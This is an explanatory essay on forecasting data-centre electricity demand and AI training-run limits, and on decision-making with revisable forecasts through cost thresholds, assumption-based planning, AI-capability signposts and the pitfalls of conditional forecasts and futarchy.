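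The Headwinds case combines two causes that have opposite effects on the price of renting chips. Weak demand for AI leaves data centres idle and lowers the price, while a grid that can't connect new sites keeps existing ones full and raises it. A forecaster who wants to update the weight on Headwinds should split it in two, because high rental prices are evidence for the grid version and against the weak-demand version.

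In its 2026 outlook, the IEA's central forecast is that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, only slightly more than it forecast before. It puts installed capacity at about 120 GW now and expects another 120 GW by 2030. The IEA now considers the more aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term because of bottlenecks, but investment in relieving those bottlenecks could push demand higher after 2030, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

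A terawatt-hour measures energy used over a period, and a gigawatt measures the rate of use. To get the average rate, divide by the 8,760 hours in a year:

1,000 TWh / 8,760 hours = 114 GW

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, which brings it to about 485 TWh. That is an average of 55 GW, a little under half of their 120 GW capacity. The IEA expects capacity to reach 240 GW in 2030, and average use would still be a little under half of it. Data centres draw less than their capacity because operators keep spare equipment in case of failures, new sites take years to fill, and demand for computing varies over the day.

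If 240 GW of data centres ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 2,100 TWh, more than twice the IEA's figure. The fraction of capacity in use is also an assumption that can change. If it rose from 48% to 60%, the same data centres would use about 1,260 TWh.

EPRI's figures for the United States imply that each gigawatt of computing equipment will use about a third more electricity in 2030 than in 2024. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) puts the computing equipment in American data centres at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. Comparing low with low and high with high, capacity grows by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0, while electricity use grows by a factor of 2.1 to 4.1. This could happen if AI servers run closer to full power than ordinary ones, or if many of the sites counted in 2024 were still filling up. A planner who applies today's rate of use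 to EPRI's gigawatts would get a much lower forecast of electricity use than EPRI's own.

### What changed in the latest revisions

Most forecasters have raised their numbers since 2024, while some grid operators and utilities have cut theirs.

| Forecast | Revision | Evidence about actual demand | Project pipeline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, US in 2030 | Up about 60% from 2024 | – | Surge in projects over 18 months | Project stages replaced growth rates |
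| BloombergNEF, US in 2035 | 106 to 194 GW in seven months | 2025 capacity 16% above forecast | 101 GW larger | Developer types forecast separately |
| IEA, world in 2030 | 945 to about 1,000 TWh | Use grew 17% in 2025 | Larger, but with more bottlenecks | – |
| PJM, summer peak in 2028 | Down 4.4 GW (2.6%) | Weaker economic and electric-vehicle forecasts | – | Signed commitments required |
| Exelon, highly probable demand | 18 to 11 GW | – | Smaller | Collateral required |

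EPRI attributes its increase mainly to the surge in projects, but its method also changed. In May 2024 it had applied annual growth rates to existing consumption. The highest of those earlier scenarios reached 403 TWh in 2030, according to Energy Central, and the new high case is nearly double that. EPRI reports a smaller increase of 60%, probably measured instead from the interim scenarios in its *Powering Data Centers* (2024).

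Part of EPRI's increase may have been overdue. In December 2024, before most of the 18-month surge, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published estimates of future consumption based on shipments of chips and other equipment. Through 2028, those estimates are roughly the same as EPRI's new ones. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is some reassurance that speculative announcements haven't misled EPRI. It also suggests that someone who watched chip shipments could have raised the forecast a year earlier.

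BloombergNEF has revised its forecast much further. The American data-centre capacity it expected in 2035 rose from about 78 GW in its April 2025 forecast to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). News reports often call these figures demand, but 194 GW is installed capacity, and average use would be lower.

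The December increase came mainly from early-stage projects, while the capacity under construction had hardly changed, according to Latitude Media's *Early-stage data centers are driving up US power demand forecasts*. The biggest reason for the July increase was growth in the pipeline, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). Some of the new evidence was firmer. Developers had more than 47 GW running at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast, and Texas had 8.9 GW instead of 7.4 GW, according to Utility Dive (2026).

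There are good reasons to doubt that all the new projects will open on time. Companies that have never built a data centre are developing 52 of the 100 largest, and those 52 total 87 GW. BloombergNEF also finds that the biggest cloud companies take 5.3 years to develop a site and other developers take 8.4 years, most of it before construction begins. A newcomer that takes 8.4 years and starts planning in mid-2026 would open its site near the end of 2034. Yet BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW. The higher forecast is plausible only if many of the added projects were already well advanced when BloombergNEF found them, or if development becomes much faster.

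Power is the other obstacle. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centres in a year. Ten more years at that rate would raise the total from 47 to 147 GW, leaving a shortfall of 47 GW in 2035. BloombergNEF itself calculates that developers would need 48 GW of on-site gas plants.

As a check, BloombergNEF built a scenario from expected sales of AI chips. It implies 42 GW more American capacity in 2030 than the main forecast, and 63 GW more in 2033. The firm treats the scenario as an upper bound because companies may buy fewer chips than expected, install more of them abroad or replace old ones sooner.

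PJM (2026) attributes its cut to new forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy, and to its new rule on signed commitments. Disappointing demand from data centres had little to do with it. The reductions also shrink with time, from 4.4 GW in 2028 to 1.6 GW in 2031. According to a later review of forecast accuracy by PJM (2026), data centres on its grid drew about 8.2 GW at the July 2025 peak, compared with a forecast of about 7.7 GW.

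Raw requests to utilities for data-centre power are several times too high as forecasts, while recent short-range forecasts of operating data centres have been somewhat too low. If a utility halves its queue of requests, a forecaster should halve her own forecast only if that forecast included the whole queue.

The IEA's central figure may also be too low. Going from 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh in 2030 requires growth of about 15.5% a year, slightly below the 2025 rate. The research firm Gartner expects growth of 26% in 2026, to 565 TWh. If that pace continued, consumption in 2030 would be about 1,420 TWh. The IEA's forecast will hold only if growth slows soon, which grid bottlenecks could plausibly cause.

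### The overestimate of 2007

S&P Global's *US National Power Demand Study* (2025) notes that American power companies have overestimated demand for long periods. Forecasters have also overestimated demand from data centres before. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported to Congress that data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006, roughly double their use in 2000. It projected that they would use about 107 TWh in 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its current rate, and about 125 TWh if efficiency followed the older trend. Three more scenarios, which assumed better management and equipment, put use between 23 and 74 TWh below the 107 TWh projection.

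Consumption stayed well below 107 TWh in those years. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who had helped with the EPA's work, estimated in 2011 that American data centres had used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010, or roughly 65 to 85 TWh. A later study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Koomey co-wrote, estimated that they used about 70 TWh in 2014.

These numbers fall inside the range of the EPA's efficiency scenarios, but Koomey found that the shortfall up to 2010 arose mainly because companies had installed far fewer servers than market analysts had predicted, rather than because of efficiency. The 2008 financial crisis reduced their spending, and *virtualisation* let them run several programs on one machine instead of several mostly idle ones. An evaluator who gave the efficiency scenarios credit for the right total would have misunderstood the cause of the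 shortfall.

Efficiency mattered more afterwards. Koomey and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity.

A financial shock could easily happen again. AI companies and their suppliers depend on investors' willingness to keep funding them, and a loss of confidence would stop early-stage projects first. This would affect forecasts for 2035, such as BloombergNEF's, more than forecasts for 2027, because developers have already started most of the sites that will be operating by then.

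Data centres have already made most of the possible savings on cooling and electrical losses. In 2006 a typical data centre used about one watt on these for every watt that reached its servers. The best large sites now use 0.2 watts or less. Cutting the total from 2.0 watts to 1.2 saved 40%, but eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 17%. Virtualisation is also less likely to help as much as it did before, because AI chips are so expensive that their owners already try hard to keep them busy.

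Chips and software are still becoming more efficient, and the IEA finds that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Data centres' total electricity use still grew by 17% in 2025, because more people used AI and some newer uses, such as agents, need much more computing. Efficiency could again hold consumption flat if the growth in use slowed, but this would probably take several years. Tom Wilson of EPRI told E&E News (*Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*) that a much more efficient server would have to be adopted very quickly to make much difference by 2028.

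Forecasters who expected flat consumption because the 2007 forecasts had been too high then underestimated growth. The Berkeley study that estimated 2014 consumption at about 70 TWh projected about 73 TWh for 2020. The laboratory later estimated that consumption had already reached 76 TWh in 2018 and rose to 176 TWh in 2023.

### Limits to training runs

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked in 2024 how large a single training run could be by 2030. It measured size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs had been growing about fourfold each year. Epoch AI estimated separately how far each of four constraints would allow that growth to go:

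| Constraint | Feasible size in 2030 (FLOP) | Central estimate, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 10,000 times |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 50,000 times |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 80,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 1,000,000 times |

*Latency* here means the time that chips spend passing results to one another. A model has to process its training data in a sequence of steps, and each step takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Beyond some size, a training run would not finish within a reasonable number of months.

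Power is the tightest of the four, and it allows about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is also roughly where fourfold annual growth leads by 2030. Epoch AI worked out the electricity for such a run from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips drawing 27 MW. The new run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to save another factor of two, and companies to train for three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so

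27 MW × 5,000 / 24 = 5.6 GW

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, and that a network of sites in different regions could have 2 to 45 GW. The largest training runs would probably have to be spread over several sites.

Later forecasts are close to this. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, estimates that the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. At that rate, power would roughly double every year for five years. By July 2026, BloombergNEF was tracking more than 70 American projects of at least 1 GW, some of up to 10 GW. If developers finish even one of the largest by 2030, Epoch AI's upper limit for a single campus will have been too low.

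BloombergNEF's two scenarios also support Epoch AI's ranking of the constraints. Expected chip sales imply more American data centres than energy supplies will allow, so power should limit growth before chips do. The data limit is harder to check. Epoch AI mostly counted text, images and video, but companies now also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the successes, which produces new training data but takes more computing. This probably makes a shortage of data less likely to stop a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but nobody can yet say by how much.

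All four limits must allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the chance of reaching that size is lower than the chance that power alone would allow it. Epoch AI estimated only whether such a run would be feasible. It might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and whether a company would choose to spend that much requires a separate forecast.

### Gigawatts and AI capability

EPRI estimates that AI uses 15–25% of data-centre electricity in the United States, with the rest going to other kinds of computing. EPRI and Epoch AI expect the power demand of American AI to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). EPRI's low case has only 56 GW of computing equipment in 2030, including equipment not used for AI. Other uses already take 30 GW or more, so adding more than 50 GW of AI would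 bring the total above 80 GW unless those uses shrink. The definitions of capacity may differ somewhat, but someone who expects 50 GW of AI should give the low case very little weight.

Even if a forecaster knows how many gigawatts AI will have, the amount of computing depends on the chips. At Llama's 1.7 kW per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 1 GW runs about 590,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training they typically achieve about 40% of that. Over 100 days, the site could complete

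590,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 100 times GPT-4. With chips that do twice as much per watt, it would be 200 times.

Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models by a factor of roughly three each year. If that continues, two years from now 1 GW could do what takes 9 GW today. EPRI's high case has only 2.4 times as much capacity as its low case, so two years of algorithmic progress could matter more to a forecast of AI capability than the entire difference between the two cases. A given amount of extra computing also does not always bring the same improvement in what AI can do, which is one reason AI 2027 estimates coding speed-up separately.

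A company also has to divide its power between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. If it uses 80% of a 5 GW network to serve customers, it has 1 GW left for training and experiments, and a surge in popularity could slow its research. Gigawatts are a better guide to how many copies of a model a company can run at once than to how capable each copy is. The number of copies matters a great deal if AI systems do much of the research, because 10 GW could run ten times as many AI researchers as 1 GW. Those researchers would still have to share the chips with their experiments.

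## Making decisions with forecasts that will be revised

A utility that serves data centres has to decide how much to build while its demand forecasts are still changing. Suppose it can build 2 GW or 4 GW of generating capacity, and demand will turn out to be either 2 GW or 4 GW. Each surplus gigawatt costs 1 (in billions of dollars, say). Each missing gigawatt costs 3, because the utility has to buy expensive power or turn customers away. If p is the probability of high demand, the expected costs are

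build 4 GW: 2 × 1 × (1 − p)

build 2 GW: 2 × 3 × p

The two are equal when p is 25%, and above that the utility should build 4 GW. If a forecaster raises p from 40% to 67%, as in the earlier example of the transformer orders, the utility should build 4 GW either way. A cut from 30% to 20% is a much smaller revision, but it reverses the decision.

The threshold is the cost of a surplus unit divided by the combined cost of a surplus unit and a missing one, here 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Because the costs are unequal, the mean forecast is a poor guide to how much to build. At p = 40%, mean demand is 2.8 GW, but building that much has an expected cost of 1.92, compared with 1.2 for building 4 GW.

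### When waiting is worth its cost

Now suppose the utility can build 2 GW this year and decide next year whether to add the rest. Building in stages costs an extra 0.5, for reserving land and equipment and for any shortage during the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if the utility expects next year's evidence to save it more than that.

| Evidence next year | Expected saving if p is now 40% | Expected saving if p is now 67% |
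|---|---|---|
| Transformer orders (60% likely if demand will be high, 20% if low) | 0 | 0 |
| Signed contracts (90% likely if high, 10% if low) | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Demand itself | 1.20 | 0.67 |

The utility saves nothing by waiting for the transformer orders, even though they would change the forecast a lot. If there are many orders, p rises from 40% to 67%, and the utility builds 4 GW. If there are few, p falls to exactly 25%, where the two sizes cost the same. In either case, the utility would have no reason to regret building 4 GW at once.

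Signed contracts are better evidence. Starting from 40%, there is a 6% chance that customers sign but demand is low, which costs 2, and a 4% chance that they don't sign but demand is high, which costs 6. Waiting for the contracts lowers the expected cost from 1.2 to 0.36, a saving of 0.84, so the utility should pay the 0.5 to wait. At 67% the contracts would save only 0.2, so it should build everything now. If waiting is possible, then, the revision from 40% to 67% does matter, because it changes when to build.

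### Assumption-based planning

Most long-range plans depend on many assumptions, and few of those have probabilities attached. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for such plans while helping the US Army think about its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. Find the assumptions that would force significant changes to the plan if they were false.
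2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Name signposts that would show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which try to keep an assumption true (or make it fail, if that would be better).
5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar applies the steps to a dinner date. If your car is unreliable, getting it repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

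For the second step, Dewar and his colleagues wanted experts to think about what could happen instead of predicting what would. They told 16 people to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and having to guess what the Army was for. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions showed which changes people thought possible, such as a United Nations force strong enough to police the world in place of the United States.

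To decide whether an action can wait, planners compare the warning they expect with the time the action takes. They can wait if a signpost will give enough notice, or if they could still act quickly enough after the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

The oil company Shell, for example, was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The platform would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to get no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined a Soviet opening to the West that ended this limit, and they named people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser. Shell had hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and by refusing to buy other oil companies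 at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

Dewar and colleagues took this story from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, and it doesn't include how many of Shell's other signposts failed. They admit that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since planners may like a method that doesn't improve their plans.

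The method also mostly omits cases where assumptions fail together. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), so Dewar and his colleagues advise planners to examine each failure separately, with rare exceptions. For data centres, joint failures may matter most, because a loss of investor confidence could break several assumptions at once.

### A signpost for AI

Suppose a government reviews its rules for advanced AI every two years. Its plan assumes that, until the next review, no company will be using AI that can complete two-week software projects on its own. METR's time horizon could serve as a signpost. Two working weeks are 80 hours, so the assumption is in serious doubt once the best AI can complete 80-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

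But if new rules take a year to pass, the government has to start a year before then. With a doubling time of four months, Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026, the time horizon grows eightfold in a year, so the government should start when it reaches 10 hours, an eighth of 80. With a doubling time of seven months, the threshold would be about 24 hours. Ten hours is the safer choice if starting late would do more harm than starting early. METR's May 2026 result was 3.1 hours. With the four-month doubling time, a government that adopted the 10-hour threshold then would have had about seven months before it had to start.

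One shaping action could be for the government to get companies to agree not to use such systems until it has tested them. A hedge could be to draft emergency rules and hire technical staff now.

Dewar and his colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. The time horizon only partly meets both criteria, because success on test tasks may not carry over to real projects, and a company may not have released its best model. The government would also need results from inside the companies, like those METR obtained at Anthropic.

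### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest much the same signpost in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that RAND published in April. They propose that planners reconsider their longer timelines when AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

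The researchers selected works using their knowledge of the field rather than a systematic search, because much of the literature consists of blog posts and forum discussions. Language models drafted most of the text from the researchers' outlines, and the researchers checked and revised it, removing errors such as references to papers that don't exist. The result is a useful guide to the debate, but it contains no new data, and a different team might have chosen different works.

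Sarma and colleagues find that nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until it does, that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years, and that outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models, which a few small teams built. The physicist's critique of the AI 2027 model is an exception, and it suggests that such checks can find a lot.

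The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than the evidence does. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A ministry that planned around either date would be relying heavily on the choice of definition.

The review's strongest claim about timing is that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as a robust signal because the methods are independent. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

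One proposal is for governments to treat AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. Different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, while help for displaced workers can wait until there is evidence of effects on jobs. But the programmes that deliver this help take years to set up, so governments have to build them before that evidence appears.

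Sarma and colleagues also caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and they think this is partly because the meaning of a threshold is hard to settle in advance. Another explanation is that nobody had promised to act when AI reached those thresholds. A government can avoid both problems by committing to hold a review within, say, 30 days of the time horizon reaching ten hours, and leaving the outcome open.

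### Planning without probabilities

A utility that builds 2 GW without stating any probabilities is still acting as if the chance of high demand were below 25%.

Planners risk treating every scenario on the list as equally likely. A utility with one low-demand and one high-demand scenario would then give high demand a 50% probability and build 4 GW. If a consultant split low demand into four scenarios (a recession, better chips, local opposition and a loss of interest in AI), the probability of high demand would drop to 20% and the utility would build 2 GW, even though nobody had learned anything new about demand.

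Planners may also pick the scenario that suits them. A utility that earns a regulated return on what it builds will favor the scenario with high demand, and a finance minister short of money will prefer the one in which AGI is decades away. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around comfortable futures, but this bias is hard to detect when planners have never stated how likely they think each scenario is.

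In practice, neither method avoids probabilities entirely. Deciding that a scenario is plausible enough to plan for involves roughly judging its probability. When a list of assumptions gets too long, Dewar and his colleagues drop those with the lowest risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure. They do so reluctantly, because this rule would once have led planners to drop the possibility that the Soviet threat to Europe would disappear.

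A reasonable compromise is to estimate the probability only as precisely as the decision requires. The utility's managers don't have to agree whether the chance of high demand is 40% or 67%, as long as they agree that it is above 25% and that they can't wait. If they disagree about that, they know what to investigate.

The threshold for acting can be much lower when one mistake would do more harm than the other. If being unprepared for AGI would do 99 times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily, a government should prepare at any probability above 1%. Sarma and colleagues point out that such arguments can justify almost any amount of precaution. Estimates of harm therefore need as much scrutiny as the forecast, including estimates of harms that are hard to see, such as the loss of research that regulation discourages.

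### When a conditional forecast misleads about a choice

Sarma and colleagues think officials underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show what their actions would change. They recommend asking how forecasts differ under different policies. This is good advice, but the obvious way of asking can give the wrong answer, because observing that a policy was adopted is different from adopting it.

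Imagine that governments restrict AI mainly after serious accidents, and that a restriction always halves the chance of a later disaster:

| | Share of futures | Chance that governments restrict AI | Disaster without restriction | Disaster with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | 20% | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| No serious accidents | 80% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

Restricting AI in every future would produce a 7% chance of disaster, and never restricting it would produce a 14% chance. Governments restrict AI in 24% of all futures, and two thirds of those are futures with accidents. The chance of disaster given restriction is therefore 2/3 × 25% + 1/3 × 2.5%, or 17.5%, compared with 7.4% given no restriction. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but someone who compared them would wrongly conclude that restricting AI more than doubles the danger.

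This problem is central to a dispute about *futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions using conditional prediction markets. In these markets, people bet on what will happen if a decision is made, and get their money back if it isn't. Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of betting on whether there will be nuclear war if the US president imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of the no-fly zone and what the order reveals about the president's mood and what else he might do.

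Dynomight also described a case with two coins, which a user of the prediction-market site Manifold then tried with real traders. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. There was a 59% chance that coin B always landed heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. The organiser would flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. A day before the market closed, the organiser would reveal which kind of coin B was. A bet on B was therefore almost safe, since traders would win if B always landed heads and probably get a refund if it didn't. They bid B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, although A was the better choice given what they knew.

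Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but considers the bias avoidable. It arises when someone decides using information that arrived after the forecast was made. He recommends asking for forecasts just before the decision, including "wait" as an option, and letting people who know what the decision-makers know take part. This works well for a board choosing a chief executive next week, but it helps much less with a forecast of what AI will be like in 2035 if governments restrict it, because governments will learn a great deal before they decide.

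In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. A reader asked whether the forecast would then have to be conditional on the random rejection. Judging by the numbers above, it would. If governments randomly dropped 5% of their restrictions, the chance of disaster given no restriction would rise only from 7.4% to 7.8%. The chance given a *randomly dropped* restriction would be 35%, exactly twice the 17.5% given a restriction, and this comparison shows the restriction's true effect. However, few governments would agree to drop restrictions on dangerous AI at random.

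More careful wording can help without a lottery. Forecasters could be told to assume that a serious accident has already happened, then estimate the chance of disaster with and without a restriction. In the example they would answer 25% and 50%. This works only if the accident is the only thing that both prompts governments to act and affects the danger. If governments also act on secret intelligence, some bias remains. Forecasters could also compare a restriction that passes by one vote with one that fails by one vote, since the two situations would otherwise be much alike.

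A question can also state the intervention, for example "suppose a court unexpectedly imposes this restriction on 1 January 2028, for reasons unrelated to AI's danger". FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial forecasting tool, similarly describes one function for how the world might turn out and another for choices the user controls. With careful wording, forecasters know which question to answer, but they still need to understand what causes what. If the court never acts, nobody can score their answers directly.

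Researchers can score forecasts of causal effects when they run experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models read researchers' plans for economic studies and predicted the size of the effects. Across 3,068 predictions based on 39 papers, they did substantially better than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. A regulator could test forecasts in a similar way by randomly choosing which companies to inspect first and asking forecasters beforehand how much difference the inspections will make. This wouldn't work for national AI laws, because nobody can randomly assign them to dozens of similar countries.
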